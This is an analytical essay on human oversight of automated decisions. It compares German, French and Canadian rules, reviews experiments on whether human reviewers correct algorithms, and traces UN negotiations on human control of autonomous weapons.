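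France would allow the automated tax bill if the government disclosed the algorithm and the taxpayer could appeal to a person, but it doesn't let software alone make decisions using sensitive data. This could have an odd result, because French taxpayers can claim a credit for trade union dues, and a claim reveals union membership. As the condition is worded, software alone could not assess the taxpayer's return if she claimed the credit, though it could assess the return of a colleague who hadn't.

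German tax offices follow a parallel rule in the tax code, which parliament adopted together with section 35a. They may assess tax entirely by machine unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in the return's field for additional information. This arrangement is sensible and takes little effort, because an official handles her case before the decision and she does not have to appeal against it afterwards.

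Under the Canadian directive, a system that applied fixed rules to structured wage data would most likely be Level I or II, so a human would not have to take part in each assessment.

### An asylum claim

Suppose a man asks for asylum, saying that police in his country beat him for organising a strike. He has a scar but no documents. If the government wrongly refuses him, he could be killed.

At least today, all four systems would keep a person involved, but for different reasons. The passenger rulings apply only by analogy, since they concern privacy. If a few unverified booking details are too unreliable to justify a search without human review, a program's estimate of whether a refugee is lying can hardly justify sending him back without it. EU asylum law also generally requires a personal interview.

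In France, the condition on sensitive data would rule out a decision by algorithm alone, because his claim depends on his political opinions. That is the right result, but it depends on what his file happens to contain. If he had instead fled a criminal gang that wanted his shop, his file might contain no sensitive data, although he would be in just as much danger.

Canada's questionnaire would probably put the system at Level III or IV, because it would score high for impact and for using sensitive, unstructured material such as interview transcripts.

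In Germany, someone who meets the legal conditions for refugee status is entitled to it, so officials have no discretion to refuse it. The administrative courts also normally review in full whether the person meets those conditions, which leaves officials without a protected margin of assessment. On a strict reading, the discretion test in section 35a therefore does not rule out automated asylum decisions. But no statute permits them, and asylum law provides for a personal hearing.

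The German test therefore fails to distinguish whether the law leaves an official any choice from whether the official must use judgment. Deciding whether the man is telling the truth takes a great deal of judgment, even though the law allows only one correct answer.

### A rule that leaves no choice

The opposite combination, a severe decision that needs almost no judgment, is harder to classify. Section 501(3A) of Australia's Migration Act, for example, requires the minister to cancel the visa of a non-citizen who is serving a full-time prison sentence for an Australian offence and has been sentenced to at least 12 months, even if she came to Australia as a baby. Her circumstances count if she asks for the cancellation to be revoked, but the first decision depends on little more than her sentence and where she is serving it.

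If another country adopted the same rule and let software apply it to the prison register, the automation would pass the German test once a statute permitted it, because the official has no choice. It would probably meet the French conditions too, provided a person decided any appeal, since a criminal conviction is not on the list of sensitive data. Deportation seems to fit the directive's description of Level IV, which includes irreversible effects, but the system's score might be too low for that level. Even with all 52 points for impact and another 28 for everything else, the system would have 80 points, or 47 per cent, and stay at Level II.

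The passenger rulings offer the best protection here, but only if the software's error rate is high enough. Matching a prison register with a visa register should be more reliable than guessing who is a drug courier, so the rulings' logic might allow a machine to cancel visas. A wrongful cancellation, however, would do far more harm than an airport search.

An official who had to apply the rule could not exempt the prisoner from deportation on the ground that she has three young children. But the official could notice that the conviction belongs to someone else with the same name, that a clerk typed 21 months instead of 12 weeks, or that a court quashed the sentence yesterday. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 such cases a year would occupy one person for about six months, which would be worthwhile if it prevented even a few wrongful deportations. Severe effects therefore justify a human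 check of the facts before the decision takes effect, even where the law leaves the official no discretion.

Discretion is a better guide to whether a person should make the decision rather than just check it, as long as it includes the kind of judgment that the asylum claim needs. But used alone, it requires human decisions in minor cases that don't need them. Section 35a prohibits a fully automated answer even if an official is only deciding whether to extend a library loan by a week "where appropriate", though few borrowers would mind getting one. Canada's approach handles the library case well but doesn't consider whether the outcome favors the applicant. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision even when the system would grant everything the applicant asked for. The passenger rulings avoid this by requiring review only before a measure that harms someone.

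A legislature could combine these ideas by requiring a human decision where a serious outcome depends on judgment, requiring a human check before any other severe decision against a person, and letting software decide the rest, with a right of appeal. Someone who believes in an absolute right would object that a machine could still in effect cancel the visa, while the official only confirmed the data. That is true, but requiring an official to make the decision would not restore the official's freedom to show mercy, because the law removed it.

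A test based on discretion also gives governments a bad incentive. Suppose a German federal agency that pays grants to small businesses may waive repayment of an overpaid grant in cases of hardship. Because the agency has a choice, section 35a requires an official to be involved. To save money, parliament could change "may waive" to "must recover" and allow software to handle the whole process. An overpaid shop owner would then lose both the official and the chance of a waiver, and the second loss would probably hurt her more.

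## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct automated decisions

Laws that require a person to check automated decisions assume that the person will notice when the software is wrong. Supporters of an absolute right often make the same assumption when they argue that human decisions protect people, and those who think oversight should depend on context need to know when it is true. Researchers have tested the assumption on volunteers, bankers and social workers, with very different results.

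### A study of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect.

He sorted the documents by their main demand. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement. None defined the word precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information for themselves.

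Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having an official click "approve" as a formality. The second kind gives officials real discretion, but they often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The third kind relies on remedies such as explanations and training, which have had disappointing results in experiments. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces over-reliance on machines without eliminating it.

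His other objection is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Having staff check each match, as EU law requires for air passengers, may not be enough. Police in London who checked live facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

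Green would make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable even if the system is accurate, as he thinks police use of facial recognition is. If not, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people would keep deciding alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would run those tests first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. It would also have to publish its reasons and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the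 council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the records and the money to run tests. But an agency has to show that officials can work with an algorithm before they use one, and does not have to show anything if it leaves them to decide alone, even if they make more mistakes that way.

### Automation bias and its opposite

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. A benefits clerk makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the software raised no alert. She makes an error of commission if she rejects a claim because the software flagged it, even though a letter on her desk proves that the claimant is entitled to the money. Time pressure and complicated tasks tend to make the bias worse,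 and having to answer for the decision tends to reduce it.

People can also trust machines too little. Psychologists have found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake may stop using it even when they know it is more accurate than they are. The same clerk can accept some wrong outputs and overturn some right ones. A warning to be sceptical could lead the clerk to accept fewer wrong outputs but overturn more right ones.

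The EU's AI Act mentions only automation bias. It requires companies that build high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the company that designs the system, although some causes of the bias, such as how an employer organises the work, are outside that company's control. Proving that an overseer was biased in a particular case is also hard, because it requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

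Green's doubts about reviewers come partly from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. They recruited members of the public online and asked them to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or get arrested again before trial, or whether borrowers would default. Only some participants saw an algorithm's risk score. According to Green, such advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people cannot tell good advice from bad, and when they depart from it their predictions usually get less accurate. Participants also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. In a later experiment, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, without realising it.

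Participants used the algorithm better when they were asked for their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, but explaining the algorithm to them did not help. A lender could do the same at little expense by hiding the software's recommendation until the loan officer has recorded her own view.

Participants in these experiments had little information that the algorithm lacked. A real loan officer can phone an applicant's employer, and a judge can question the defendant. The results are therefore better evidence about people who approve scores on a screen than about people who investigate cases.

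### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

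Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a program that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw recommendations from a program that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

Even so, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared among those who used the fair program, while those who used the discriminatory program favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination, although the professionals could reject any recommendation.

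Yet the professionals did not follow either program closely. When a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the recommendations every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Even so, they followed the programs often enough to pick up the discrimination.

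The researchers also conclude that professionals overrode the fair program to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. Their figures support this less clearly, because personal preferences influenced choices about equally whether professionals had the fair program, the discriminatory one or none.

The experiment left out some of what recruiters do. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they could add most by judging an applicant's particular situation and personal qualities, but the experiment had shown them only a table of six characteristics for each applicant. The interviews also revealed that participants put their employer's interests first when these conflicted with fairness, a problem that more information would not solve.

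The usual minimum requirements of authority, information and time therefore leave out motive. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes an account of effective oversight that adds "fitting intentions" to control and access to information. A recruiter with the authority to correct discrimination may not use it if she expects her manager to complain about every recommendation she overrides. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor results and set clear rules for overriding the software, rather than depend on individual overseers.

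### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

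The researchers compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores vary. On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

That average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

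One group of researchers tested people with AI systems that were right 73 per cent of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. People who identified birds from photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst on tasks that people do badly, which are also the tasks where automation is most attractive.

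Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The meta-analysis does not support this, because it compares each combination of human and AI with a standard that rises as the AI improves. If the accuracy of the AI for hotel reviews rose from 73 to 85 per cent, and that of people using it rose from 69 to 78 per cent, those people would be further behind the AI than before but would make fewer mistakes. Wilson and colleagues are more convincing when they complain that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without any evidence of what the human achieves.

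### Newer models

The 2024 review mostly covered older kinds of AI, which classify things or predict outcomes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

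The pattern has persisted despite a large change in technology. The deficit looks bigger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks were different, so this is not good evidence that people are getting worse at working with AI. Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. In the new review, AI helped people more in experiments that included explanations, although other features of those experiments may be responsible. The earlier review had found that explanations made no significant difference.

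Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed studies, and because peer review is slow, few of the experiments could have used the best models of late 2026.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a question-answering experiment. People working with AI systems got 81.7 per cent of answers right, while people alone got slightly more than a third. The teams also beat an imaginary judge who always picked the best AI on the team for each question, which would have got about three-quarters right. But only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI responses, so much of the benefit probably came from choosing well between two answers, which is easier than finding the flaw in one. A welfare office could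 use the same idea by running two different systems and sending a claim to an official whenever they disagree.

### Child protection workers who overruled the tool

From August 2016, workers on the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most of the families that callers reported. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculated the score from public records, such as criminal history and earlier contact with welfare services. The workers decided which families to investigate. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would enter foster care, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

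A software fault then caused the tool to calculate some scores from incorrect data, which allowed a test that would have put children at risk if run deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 11,802 reports to compare the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases marked as mandatory, but 57 per cent of those that the tool had marked by mistake.

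Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. After investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the first group but 15 per cent of the rest, which suggests the workers had picked out the right families.

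Workers still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly marked, though some may have needed a visit for other reasons. They also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had said, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who had always worked with the tool would do as well.

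*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the Allegheny tool had decided alone. In cases where workers had a choice, 67.9 per cent of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points.

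The comparison is not quite like for like, because the county would have investigated more families overall if it had followed the simulated tool. But a stricter rule gives a similar result. If the county had investigated only the cases marked as mandatory, it would have covered 32.5 per cent of the Black children and 20.8 per cent of the white children, still a gap of 11.7 points.

Before the tool was introduced, the gap in the workers' decisions was 7.8 points. The workers therefore seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap, but their own decisions became hardly more equal. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool came into use.

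It is less clear whether the Allegheny workers or the tool was more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right 4.5 percentage points more often than the workers. After the county sent them corrected data, they found that the workers were right 2 points more often. They now draw no conclusion about which was better, so their results do not prove that people outperform algorithms.

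A randomised trial in Colorado provides better evidence that a tool and its users can work well together. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on 4,681 children whose families came to the attention of one county over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers could see a risk score for only some families, chosen at random. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The effect on a broader index of harm only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), so another trial might find a smaller benefit.

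This shows that the tool helped the workers, but it does not directly show that the workers improved on the tool, because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a third group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but this depends on assumptions about children whom the teams handled differently. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial of risk scores in bail hearings that had the same limitation.

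The details of the Colorado trial help explain why its results differ from those in Italy and Germany. The score summarised a family's past and did not include the caller's new allegation. Each team read out the allegation before anyone looked up the score, then discussed the family until everyone agreed. The social workers therefore had important information that the tool lacked, and could start forming a view before seeing its prediction. The recruiters and bankers had only the facts that the program could also use, and they saw its grades from the start.

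### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers overturn some correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so the number of mistakes they fix can overstate the benefit of review. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who checks them all corrects 30 of the wrong decisions, leaving 70, but also overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct ones, adding 45. The number of errors rises from 100 to 115.

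If she wrongly overturned 30 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 3.3 per cent, the total number of errors would stay the same. More generally, if the software gets a share p of decisions wrong and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only when she wrongly overturns less than c × p / (1 − p) of the correct decisions.

| Software's error rate | Break-even rate if she corrects 30% of errors | Break-even rate if she corrects 60% of errors |
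|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

As the software improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that they could wrongly change. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of errors must leave about 997 of every 1,000 correct decisions alone to avoid introducing more errors than they remove. Few people are that consistent, which may be one reason why human-AI combinations do badly when the AI is already better than the person.

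Reviewing only contested cases can help a great deal. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claimants contest the result, including 60 of the 100 who received a wrong decision. The same reviewer corrects 18 of those 60 and overturns 7 of the 140 correct decisions, so errors fall from 100 to 89. Her break-even rate rises to 12.9 per cent. However, the other 40 wrong decisions are never reviewed.

This works only if people with wrong decisions are more likely to complain. If everyone were equally likely to complain, the 200 contested cases would include just 20 errors. She would correct 6 and add 9, and her break-even rate would again be 3.3 per cent. Huq's worry that confident people will appeal against correct refusals therefore matters a lot for the arithmetic. A good appeal form could reduce the problem by asking for evidence of the software's mistake, such as a payslip.

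So far the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If all 1,000 decisions in the first example were refusals, the reviewer would correctly pay 30 people and wrongly pay 45. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment should still want her to review the decisions. Extra errors are much harder to accept in child protection, where an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and a missed one can lead to a child's death.

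Reviewers might also protect against sudden failures like the one in Allegheny County. Suppose the software normally gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, but 20 per cent in a month when it has a fault. The reviewer from the first example would raise the number of errors per 1,000 decisions from 20 to 63 in a normal month and lower it from 200 to 180 in a faulty one. She would reduce total errors only if faulty months were more than twice as common as normal ones. Staff would do better to recheck a random sample every week and stop the software when errors jump.

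An employer can measure how often a reviewer corrects wrong automated decisions, and how often they overturn right ones, by slipping in cases whose correct answer it already knows. This is much harder in parole or child protection, where people may disagree about the answer for years or never learn it.

### What accuracy leaves open

Experiments can estimate how many extra errors human decisions produce, but they cannot determine whether a person is owed a human decision even when it is less accurate. If being judged by a machine violates claimants' dignity, respecting that dignity means accepting the 15 extra errors in the example. Otherwise, 15 more people get the wrong result for no benefit.

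Error counts also don't measure everything people want from oversight. Corrêa and colleagues connect oversight with fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy, and with less biased results.

Researchers sometimes disagree about what an accurate decision would be. The Allegheny tool predicted events such as a child's removal to foster care, but an investigation can itself make removal more or less likely. The workers also had a different goal from predicting these events, so Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring them on the outcomes the tool predicts to judging a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

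The evidence still creates difficulties for both sides. Someone who defends an absolute right on the ground that people catch machines' mistakes should accept exceptions where people don't catch them. She could base the right on dignity instead, but then she couldn't also promise fewer errors. Those who would require human oversight only where it improves decisions need tests of whether it does. In 2022, Green found that none of the policies he reviewed required an agency to test how well people and the algorithm worked together before using the system.

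## Autonomous weapons: the strongest case for an unconditional rule

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. A person whom they wrongly kill cannot appeal, unlike someone whom software wrongly refuses a loan. Supporters of an absolute right to human oversight also have a legal argument here that they lack for loans and benefits. The right to life is non-derogable, so if it included a rule that only a human may decide to kill, no government could suspend that rule in an emergency.

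### What the right to life forbids

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life "arbitrarily", so some killings are lawful. Police may, for example, shoot a gunman to save his hostages. In war, what counts as arbitrary depends mainly on international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict. These rules let soldiers kill enemy fighters who are not threatening anyone at that moment, but prohibit attacks on civilians and on anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Similarly, the European Convention on Human Rights allows no derogation from the right to life except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

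A state therefore can't suspend the ban on arbitrary killing, but that ban rules out autonomous weapons entirely only if every killing in which a machine chose the victim is arbitrary. The UN Human Rights Committee came close to this view in 2018 in General Comment 36, its interpretation of Article 6. It said that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raised difficult questions about the right to life. But it concluded that states should not develop and use them "unless it has been established" that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law. This conditional rule puts the burden of proof on the state, much as Green would for public-sector algorithms.

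The right to life is more restrictive in policing, where human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Suppose a government mounts a gun on a border fence to fire automatically at anyone who climbs over. A human guard would have to consider whether the climber was armed, could be arrested or was a boy fetching a ball. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wrote in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that such uses "would likely be incompatible" with human rights law. As long as no machine can reliably judge whether force is a last resort, the right to life rules out the border gun even in an emergency. However, a state could later argue that a better machine met the standard.

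### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants governments to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons "in all circumstances". The ban would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, or whose target profile (the pattern of heat, shape or movement it treats as a target) represents people. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. They also want to ban weapons whose effects the operator can't predict, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

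The proposed wording closely resembles the definition in the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. A mine is a crude autonomous weapon, and *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists mines among weapons with autonomous functions. The mine treaty shows that governments can agree to ban a type of weapon unconditionally, but also that such a ban can be fragile, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. In the Human Rights Committee's view, states can't leave the Covenant in this way, so campaigners would gain a lot if they could derive their ban from the right to life.

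The ICRC's first reason for the ban is that these weapons would pose a significant risk of unlawful killing in almost any realistic battle it can imagine. For example, a wounded soldier crawling away from the fighting may produce the same sensor readings as an able-bodied soldier crawling into position. This argument is persuasive today, but it would become weaker if better sensors made it possible to tell the two apart.

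The concern about the proliferation of autonomous weapons applies even if the weapons are accurate. A militia that wants to kill every man in a village would find an accurate weapon more useful than an inaccurate one. This risk is a good reason for a ban without exceptions, even if the potential victims have no absolute right to a human decision.

An ICRC expert also objected on grounds of dignity, saying that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". But gunners who fire artillery at a position 30 kilometres away never see the men they kill, and the laws of war allow this. Artillery does differ in that an officer chose the place and the moment, but an officer who confines an autonomous weapon to one field for ten minutes has made almost the same choice.

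The ICRC's proposed ban would still let autonomous weapons choose and attack "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, even though destroying a tank usually kills its crew. The ICRC's reason is that a tank remains a military target, while a bus that carried troops in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. This restriction is sensible because it reduces the risk to civilians, but it would not satisfy anyone who believes that a machine must never decide whether a person dies.

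### Speed, accuracy and limits set in advance

Suppose a ship's radar detects eight missiles 20 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres per second. The crew has less than 29 seconds, or about three and a half seconds per missile if an officer must approve each shot. Singapore raised this problem when government experts met in September 2026. It doubted that anyone could "intervene meaningfully" in so short a time, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

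Older defensive systems can still leave their users in control. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that the operator is nearby, notices when circumstances change and can switch the system off. The targets are also simple, such as rockets in the sky, so the operator can understand what will make the system fire.

Missile defence is therefore a decisive objection to requiring human approval of every shot, but not to the ICRC's ban, because the system fires at missiles, not people. The case is harder when the target is a crewed aircraft, though the ICRC's wording would probably still permit the shot if the system recognises aircraft rather than people.

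Opponents of a ban also argue that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia claimed, without giving figures, that these weapons had "big advantages" in this respect. The claim is plausible in some situations, since a machine does not panic or take revenge, and can hold its fire at some risk to itself. If the claim proved true of weapons that target people, supporters of an unconditional ban would have to accept that the ban would lead to more deaths.

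But a lower error rate would be very hard to prove. Researchers can test a loan officer with cases whose correct answer they know. On a battlefield, the enemy tries to deceive the sensors, and nobody may ever learn who the dead were. Even with a lower error rate, wrongful deaths could rise if cheap weapons led armies to attack more often. If 10 in every 100 attacks killed a civilian, 1,000 attacks would kill 100. If autonomous weapons halved that rate but armies made 3,000 attacks, 150 civilians would die.

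The most important argument against requiring approval of each attack is that people can exercise control earlier. Suppose an officer sends drones to destroy tanks in a valley five kilometres by five. After checking that there are no civilian vehicles in the valley, she limits the drones to 30 minutes and four attacks. She does not pick the individual tanks, but she has a good idea of what will happen. If she gave the drones a week to search an area of 100 kilometres by 100, they would cover 400 times the area for 336 times as long. She could not foresee what they would find, and it would be misleading to say that she had decided what they attacked.

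The ICRC accepts this argument for weapons that attack objects. It told the September meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily demand "direct human control over a weapon system itself". The dispute about these weapons is therefore mostly over how tight the limits must be and whether the officer must be able to change her mind after launch.

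### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

Governments have discussed these questions for about ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

The draft of November 2024 included a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This came close to joining the two positions, because it would have ruled out uncontrolled weapons without exception but let the amount of control required vary with the circumstances. A system defending a ship at sea might need only an officer who can switch it off, while one operating near a town might need approval for each attack.

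By December 2025 the ban on weapons without such control had gone. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, context-appropriate human judgement and control was "needed" to ensure that weapons complied with international law. States "should" provide it through several measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
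- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or have it disable itself

The draft still prohibited weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, and the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as that law requires. But Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons for lacking human control. The draft's wording treats control as a means of complying with other rules, so a state could argue that a weapon that complies with those rules needs very little human control.

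In September 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation, while Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might allow a machine to control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) likewise recommended attaching "human" to both words.

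States also disagreed about what must happen after launch. The chair's text would have allowed indirect control, as long as people determined from the expected effects that an attack would be lawful. Norway thought this might imply that a decision before activation was always enough, although humanitarian law requires constant care during an attack. Israel thought the text was too strict because it might require a human determination for each use.

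Suppose a convoy of refugees enters the valley ten minutes after the officer launches her drones. Under Norway's proposal, she must be able to act on a new judgement if the law requires her to make one, for example by calling the drones back. Israel's proposal would require only that the use of the weapon comply with humanitarian law, by whatever process. If the drones identified the refugees and did not attack them, that would be enough. Norway's approach protects the refugees better because it does not rely entirely on the software working as expected.

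The group adopted its report on 4 September. The chair said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Hours earlier, Türkiye had stated on the record that this phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. A few days later, Russia argued that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide".

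Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, which no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Of these omissions, predictability matters most for controlling a weapon in advance, because an officer can limit its effects only if she knows roughly what it will do.

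On most of the disputed points, the wording therefore favours those who think oversight should depend on context. Supporters of an unconditional rule keep the principle that some human judgement is always needed, but the text leaves open how much, and it does not ban weapons that target people. Many of them accepted this as a starting point. The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch said the same of the final text. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the British campaign group Article 36 wrote that the missing ban on anti-personnel weapons was critical but unlikely to be resolved soon.

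The report's definition also leaves a gap that resembles the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. As quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! post by the lawyer Aurel Sari, it covers lethal systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier version did not cover software that only recommends targets, and the new wording probably doesn't either. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation could approve 180 attacks an hour, and no rule about autonomous weapons would apply.

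In other respects the definition may be very broad. Sari notes that it depends on what a system can do, so it might cover a distant sensor merely because the sensor's data could reach an autonomous weapon. He does not consider this necessarily a flaw, but states might then have to review the legality of such sensors as if they were part of a weapon.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's member states met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report, and on 21 November they gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They left the decision on whether it will be binding until after the drafting, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

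Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. They could not outvote the others because the convention's 128 parties also decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

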